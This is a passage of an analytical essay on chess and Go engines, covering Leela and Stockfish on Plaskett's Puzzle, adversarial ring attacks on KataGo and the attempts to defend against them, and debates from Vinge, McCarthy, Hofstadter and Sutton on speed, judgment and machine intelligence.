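Leela did worse than Stockfish on Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves. The solution starts with a knight check, gives up the knight two moves later, and includes promoting pawns to pieces weaker than a queen. When the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed the puzzle to leading players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

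In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) moved one black knight to correct a flaw in the original puzzle, then gave it to both engines. Stockfish 14 found the mate after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela examined 60 million positions and did not find it.

Leela's policy gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and a capture on e3 a probability of 15.8%. The search then widened the gap, devoting 92.5% of its effort to the capture and 7.4% to the winning move. White stays behind in material until mate, so nearly every visit to the winning line returned a poor value, which made the search less likely to explore it again.

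When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions. In the failed search, about 4.4 million of the 60 million positions it examined (7.4%) came after that move, so it may have been close to finding the mate. If that share had held, a search of about 74 million positions would have been enough.

Once it had the first move, Stockfish needed around 500 million positions to find the rest of the solution. Leela needed far fewer, which Maharaj and colleagues count as a strength. But Leela takes much longer on each position. Maharaj and colleagues give speeds from a 2021 TCEC cup final of 150 million positions a second for Stockfish and 140,000 for Leela. At those speeds, Stockfish would find the rest of the solution in about 3 seconds and Leela in about 39. By the same conversion, Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish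 on the full puzzle and still failed to solve it.

Stockfish was also slow because it initially ranked the winning move too low. After 77 seconds on the original version of the puzzle, the move was not among its top five. Stockfish searches low-ranked moves less deeply, and Maharaj and colleagues think it probably ranked this move, a sacrifice, near the bottom. But its shortcuts matter less as the search gets deeper, so it eventually examined the line properly. Leela's search also returns to neglected moves, but the bonus that makes it do so grows only roughly as the square root of the number of visits.

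One puzzle is very little evidence, and composers try to make the right moves look wrong, but there is some other support. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a DeepMind chess paper, cites Steingrimsson's conclusion that Leela struggles to generalise to puzzle positions. It also mentions Crystal, a puzzle-solving program that Joseph Ellis derived from Stockfish. Its existence suggests that ordinary Stockfish gives up some ability in strange positions to play normal games better.

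### Rings of stones in Go

The most serious known errors of judgment are in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

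The first attacker exploited a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit with a handwritten rule about passing, then trained a second attacker.

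The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence. Its estimate then collapses, often just one move before it loses the ring, when it is too late to save the stones.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
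|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker ran only 600, and giving it more did not help.

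The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't win by playing good Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against several other strong Go programs.

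At least one other program of this type has a weakness like KataGo's. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move. Still, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they did not test their attack on a chess engine.

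### Training the weakness away

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, with 0.08% of its self-play games starting from them at first. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo running just 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

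Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the latest KataGo. In the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. This tested Wu's suggestion about the cause of the weakness. KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, combines each point with its neighbours layer by layer, so it might have learned a local way of judging whether a group is alive that fails for large groups.

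New attackers beat all three defences. The table shows their results against programs running 65,536 simulations per move. The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the team worked.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
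| Transformer | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the transformer program was weaker than KataGo in ordinary games. All four attackers used some kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues write that the differences between the rings are subtle for humans and barely affect how hard they are to defend against. But a network that had learned to handle one ring often failed against another.

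Since changing the type of network did not remove the problem, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that tries to build such a ring, so training would do little to teach it to judge one correctly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

The defences did make attacks harder to train. The final attacker in the nine-round experiment needed 26% as much training computation as the program it attacked, compared with 14% for the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, though finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

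*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that combines the type of layer AlphaZero uses with transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. But those games came from an attacker trained against KataGo. Earlier defences had also worked well against an existing attacker but failed against a new one, so this result doesn't show that the mixed network is safe.

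KataGo moved to a transformer in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of the network against a newly trained attacker. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

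### When more search repairs a wrong judgment

More search usually made these attacks less successful, but by how much depended on the attack. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers used a different method, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones because it predicts that it will recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations, but it held up less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

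This difference makes sense because the gift fails within a few moves, so a somewhat larger search can reach the position where the recapture is illegal. A ring can take much longer to capture. Until the capture is close, the network rates the ring as safe. The search averages those ratings and is unlikely to spend many simulations on moves that would save the ring.

Training and search can also work together. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the program that had been through nine rounds of defensive training. The attacker won 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations, but only 4% when it ran 4,096, even after the attacker had trained further. The original KataGo still lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations. The defensive training had not removed the error, but it had evidently improved the network's judgment enough that a moderate search could usually correct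 it.

### In what sense is KataGo superhuman?

KataGo is clearly superhuman in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it in July 2026. He received a two-stone handicap and extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the handicap's value at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

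Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. That is a sensible way to protect a lead, and it does not involve rings. Even with so much help, the best human player beat KataGo only narrowly, whereas Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won.

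No set of Elo ratings can fit this cycle of reliable wins, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings imply that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A should beat C.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its conclusion on the ring attack. That conclusion is right if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably win, but it seems too strong if the word refers to results against people who play normally. Tseng and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires a program to avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and none of the programs they tested met it.

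The same post asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or a large number of errors that attackers could keep finding. The results of later experiments fall between these two possibilities. Most of the reliable attacks exploit the same weakness, which suggests that the fault is limited. But three different defences failed to remove that weakness, and the gift attack exposed a second one.

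## Do these engines stand for faster minds and better minds?

Vinge's weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and his strongly superhuman mind is better in some way that speed alone doesn't explain. Deep Blue is not a good example of the first, nor is AlphaZero a good example of the second.

### Deep Blue was not a fast grandmaster

To speed up a grandmaster, one would have to keep the grandmaster's judgment and change only the clock. Deep Blue's judgment was much cruder. Hsu thought its evaluation function graded single positions no better than a middling amateur. Marsland and Björnsson list concepts that the programs of the time lacked altogether, including long-term planning and coordination between pieces, and thought that no human could reach master strength without them. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, pointed out that Deep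 Blue could not even answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision (VentureBeat, 2018). Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes, 230 million times as many, and beat Kasparov by a single point. Vinge's prisoner was only a million times as fast as the jailers. At that speedup, a grandmaster would get almost six years of thinking time in a three-minute move. Nobody can run this test, but it is hard to believe that Kasparov with six years per move would only narrowly beat Kasparov with three minutes.

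Deep Blue therefore shows that an enormous advantage in speed can outweigh worse judgment. Vinge's claim is different, but Deep Blue gives it some indirect support. A machine with Deep Blue's speed and a grandmaster's judgment would presumably have been stronger than Deep Blue, so a sped-up grandmaster would probably be superhuman at chess. But we can't infer from the match how strong such a player would be.

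### AlphaZero was fast as well

AlphaZero examines 60,000 positions a second, so it takes less than two milliseconds to get through the 100 positions that Hassabis said a grandmaster examines per decision. Its victories therefore can't show that better judgment is enough without speed, and Hassabis did not say they did. He called AlphaZero less efficient than a grandmaster but a thousand times more efficient than the handcrafted engines.

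The figure of 100 counts only the positions a player is aware of considering. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) wrote that when people told him grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. He tended to agree with them, but pointed out that we don't notice almost anything that happens in our minds. A grandmaster might unconsciously compare the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, and a program that did this explicitly would look as blind as Deep Blue.

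If McDermott is right, counting positions makes people look slower than they are. Counting arithmetic operations instead doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how many a brain performs. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. AlphaZero certainly examined more positions per second than a person does, but it is uncertain whether it did more computation.

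### Engines that come closer

Braun's experiment comes closest to a pure gain in speed, because it kept one network and changed only the number of searches. The program gained about 1,600 Elo points while its judgment of a single position stayed the same, as Vinge's idea of a faster clock requires. But the network learned nothing during a game, whereas a sped-up human with six years to think about a move would keep learning and soon have better judgment too.

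Leela with a small search is the best candidate for an engine that plays better than people at roughly human speed. In the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, Leela with 400 simulations was 559 Elo points above the 270M network, which corresponds to a score of about 96%. That network, with some help from Stockfish in won positions, had reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people. Leela would therefore probably beat the best humans at blitz while examining only a few hundred positions per move, about as many as a grandmaster does according to DeepMind's graphic. The case is weaker at slower time controls, because people use the extra time well and nobody seems to have played such a match.

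Vinge also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. A team like this adds fast search to a grandmaster's judgment. But the computer also evaluates positions itself, so the team would be no purer an example of speed than Deep Blue.

AlphaZero's training fits Vinge's question about the dog better than any of its games do. In *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, Crowder (2018) remarks that AlphaZero's 44 million games of self-play were much more practice than humans ever get. At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years. AlphaZero started with random moves and needed nine hours, so in this case a great deal of fast experience did produce insight. But DeepMind had designed a procedure that turned the experience into better judgment, which makes AlphaZero more like the dog that somebody cleverly rewires before speeding it up.

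### What a board game leaves out

Chess and Go have exact rules and end in a clear result, and both players can see the whole position. A program can compute exactly which position each move leads to, so it can search without making mistakes about the rules, and it can practise for as long as it has computing power. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the philosopher John Searle called chess "trivial" from a mathematical point of view for this sort of reason, and contrasted it with football and war.

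These features probably make speed more useful in chess and Go than elsewhere. A scientist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the experiment to finish, and a general can't calculate an enemy's replies from a list of legal moves. The same features also make judgment unusually easy to learn. AlphaZero could generate millions of complete games in an afternoon, each with an unambiguous result. A company or a government may wait years to find out whether one decision was right. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a ratio from an earlier experiment, such as a better network being equivalent to a hundred times as much search, to science or politics.

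What engines learn may not carry over even to a slightly different game. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as ordinary chess by dividing the board into parts, but he expected the programs of 1997 to be unable to search deeply. AlphaZero's chess network could not accept the wider board without a redesign, because its input is a set of 8 × 8 grids. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that systems which master a specific skill often fail at slightly modified tasks. They suggest that AlphaZero's method might extend to any game of perfect information, but most of what people do is not such a game.

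But the same features allow a clean comparison, because researchers can change one part of the program and replay the same position. They can't rerun a war to see how a faster-thinking general would have done. Biologists make a similar trade-off when they study fruit flies, which breed quickly, and then check whether the results hold in other animals.

The limits matter more for some claims than for others. Chess is enough to refute the claim that speed can never make up for worse judgment, because refuting it takes only one counterexample. Chess also shows that a program can turn search into judgment. It can't show that either will happen in every field, or what resources it would take.

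### Was Deep Blue's search a kind of thought?

McCarthy thought Deep Blue's victory revealed more about engineering than about intelligence. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after the match, he wrote that the machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, and he took this as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence. Chess had been called the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, and he complained that programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

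McCarthy thought programmers had substituted computing power for three things that human players do. People discard unpromising moves without examining them. They avoid a move that has failed in a similar position, unless something important has changed. They also analyse parts of the board separately before considering how they interact. McCarthy wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, perhaps to one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers would have to work on these problems again.

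Later results support him on the waste. The tests of Stockfish 8 suggest that a 1994 desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level with a better program. Selection also came back, in AlphaZero's policy and Stockfish's pruning. His second complaint was somewhat unfair, since Marsland and Björnsson describe programs that kept track of moves that had worked in one position and tried them early in others. His claim about Go was wrong, at least as advice to programmers. He held that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary", but 19 years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without being programmed to divide the board. Its networks may have learned to do something similar.

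In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), quoted by Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any chess program able to beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, he told the *New York Times*, as reported in The Spokesman-Review, that he used to think chess required thought: "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

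McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In his view, denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap. He agreed that the machine was not really intelligent, but only because it could do nothing but play chess and could not even recognise a chess piece. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of steps that are not themselves intelligent, so Deep Blue's reliance on such steps does not prove that it isn't thinking.

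McDermott's argument is stronger than Hofstadter's. Deep Blue and AlphaZero, even with the latter's learned judgment, both confirm that superhuman chess does not require general intelligence, but it may still involve thinking. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, told the same newspaper that Deep Blue combined brute force and selectivity as people do, in a different ratio. Deep Blue's search supports his description, because it followed forcing lines deeper than others. Hofstadter's position also has the awkward consequence that any ability would stop counting as thought once a machine acquired it.

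Davis defended a different part of Hofstadter's book, the idea that a reasoner must be able to step outside a system and look at it from above. He argued that Kasparov had done this to find Deep Blue's weaknesses and win the 1996 match. Kasparov couldn't repeat it in 1997. Pelrine's wins against KataGo are a later example, although a program discovered the attack first. A player who understands how an engine goes wrong can beat it without being better at the game in general.

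Hofstadter later took the machines more seriously. In an interview with Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, he listed Kasparov's defeat and the success of Go programs among the "unreachable goals" whose fall had upset his beliefs. By then he mostly feared language models, which he described as both much faster and much more knowledgeable than people. That combines Vinge's two kinds of advantage, but the evidence for it has to come from language models rather than chess.

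### Smarter play or more computation?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, thought chess programs were making progress in judgment, which McCarthy had thought was being neglected. In October 2002 Deep Fritz drew a match 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 2.5 million positions a second, 1.3% of Deep Blue's 200 million. In an essay on the match, quoted at length in *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* (Tueschen, 2003), Kurzweil concluded that Deep Fritz played at about Deep Blue's level because it used pattern recognition to discard bad lines. He blamed its failure to win on its lower speed.

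Tueschen went too far in dismissing the match as a commercial show whose result meant nothing, but eight games are very few. If half were draws, a 4–4 score is compatible with a strength gap of nearly 200 Elo points in either direction. Kasparov also tied two matches in 2003 against programs running on ordinary commercial servers, which makes rough equality more believable.

If it was real, better programming had made up for a large difference in speed. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that experts around 2004 valued each doubling of speed at 50 Elo points. Deep Fritz was slower by a factor of 80, or a little over six doublings, which should have lowered its rating by more than 300 points. It is less clear whether this counts as judgment. The most common way to discard lines at the time was null-move pruning, which relies on a shallow search. If Deep Fritz relied on that, "pattern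 recognition" overstates what it was doing.

Kurzweil expected personal computers to reach Deep Blue's speed in six years, and forecast in ChessBase's *¿Humanos más listos y ordenadores más tontos?* (2003) that programs running on them would routinely beat people by the end of the decade. The programs didn't need that speed, as one that examined about 8 million positions a second beat Kramnik in 2006.

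Kasparov (2018) gave a similar account of AlphaZero in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial for *Science*. He credited its victory over Stockfish to "superior understanding" and called it the embodiment of working smarter, not harder. AlphaZero did examine far fewer positions, and the later experiment that replaced only Stockfish's evaluation confirms that learned judgment can be worth more than speed. But AlphaZero probably did more arithmetic than Stockfish, and by that measure it worked harder. It also became much weaker at shogi when DeepMind cut its thinking time.

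Kasparov went further and wrote that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth", because it had programmed itself and so was free of human prejudices. KataGo's blind spot for rings in Go, which human amateurs can exploit, is good evidence against this, because KataGo also learned by playing itself. Kasparov did acknowledge that learning systems would sometimes miss exceptions to their own rules.

Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that methods using more and more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge, and he regards both machines as examples. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. On this view, a designer can use speed either to let an engine look ahead during a game or to train its judgment beforehand.

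Deep Blue is a poor example of Sutton's thesis. He credits its win to massive, deep search, but its team spent most of the time between the two matches on handwritten chess knowledge, and one of its chips beat commercial programs at equal speed. The longer history of chess engines supports his thesis much better. Stockfish's developers deleted the last of their handwritten evaluation in 2023, and AlphaZero never had one.

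Human design still mattered in the methods that used the computation. Rodney Brooks's reply the following week, *A Better Lesson*, connected Sutton's essay with a preference for learning networks and massive computing power over purpose-built structures. Game engines have gained a lot from such structures, including NNUE's quickly updated first layer and the links between squares in Monroe and Chalmers's network.

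Sutton's idea that search and learning draw on a common resource is also a reason not to treat speed and judgment as separate routes. Jones found that in Hex, ten times the training replaced about 93% of the search. But training and search are not necessarily interchangeable in every position. KataGo lost most of its games to the ring attack even with 10 million simulations per move, but after defensive training it needed only a moderate search to beat one new attacker almost every time.

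Later writers have used chess to support almost opposite views of machine intelligence. In a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that simple brute force had crushed Kasparov and that Deep Blue's feat could not be compared to cognition. *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) also calls learning systems brute force. The label is fair as a description of how much they compute, but it hides the difference between examining nearly every move and choosing a few. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work led to modern neural networks, says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that making computers good at chess required giving them intuition. Deep Blue and the early versions of Stockfish are counterexamples, since both beat or outclassed the best humans with handwritten evaluation functions. His description fits Go, where no program reached professional strength without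 learned judgment.
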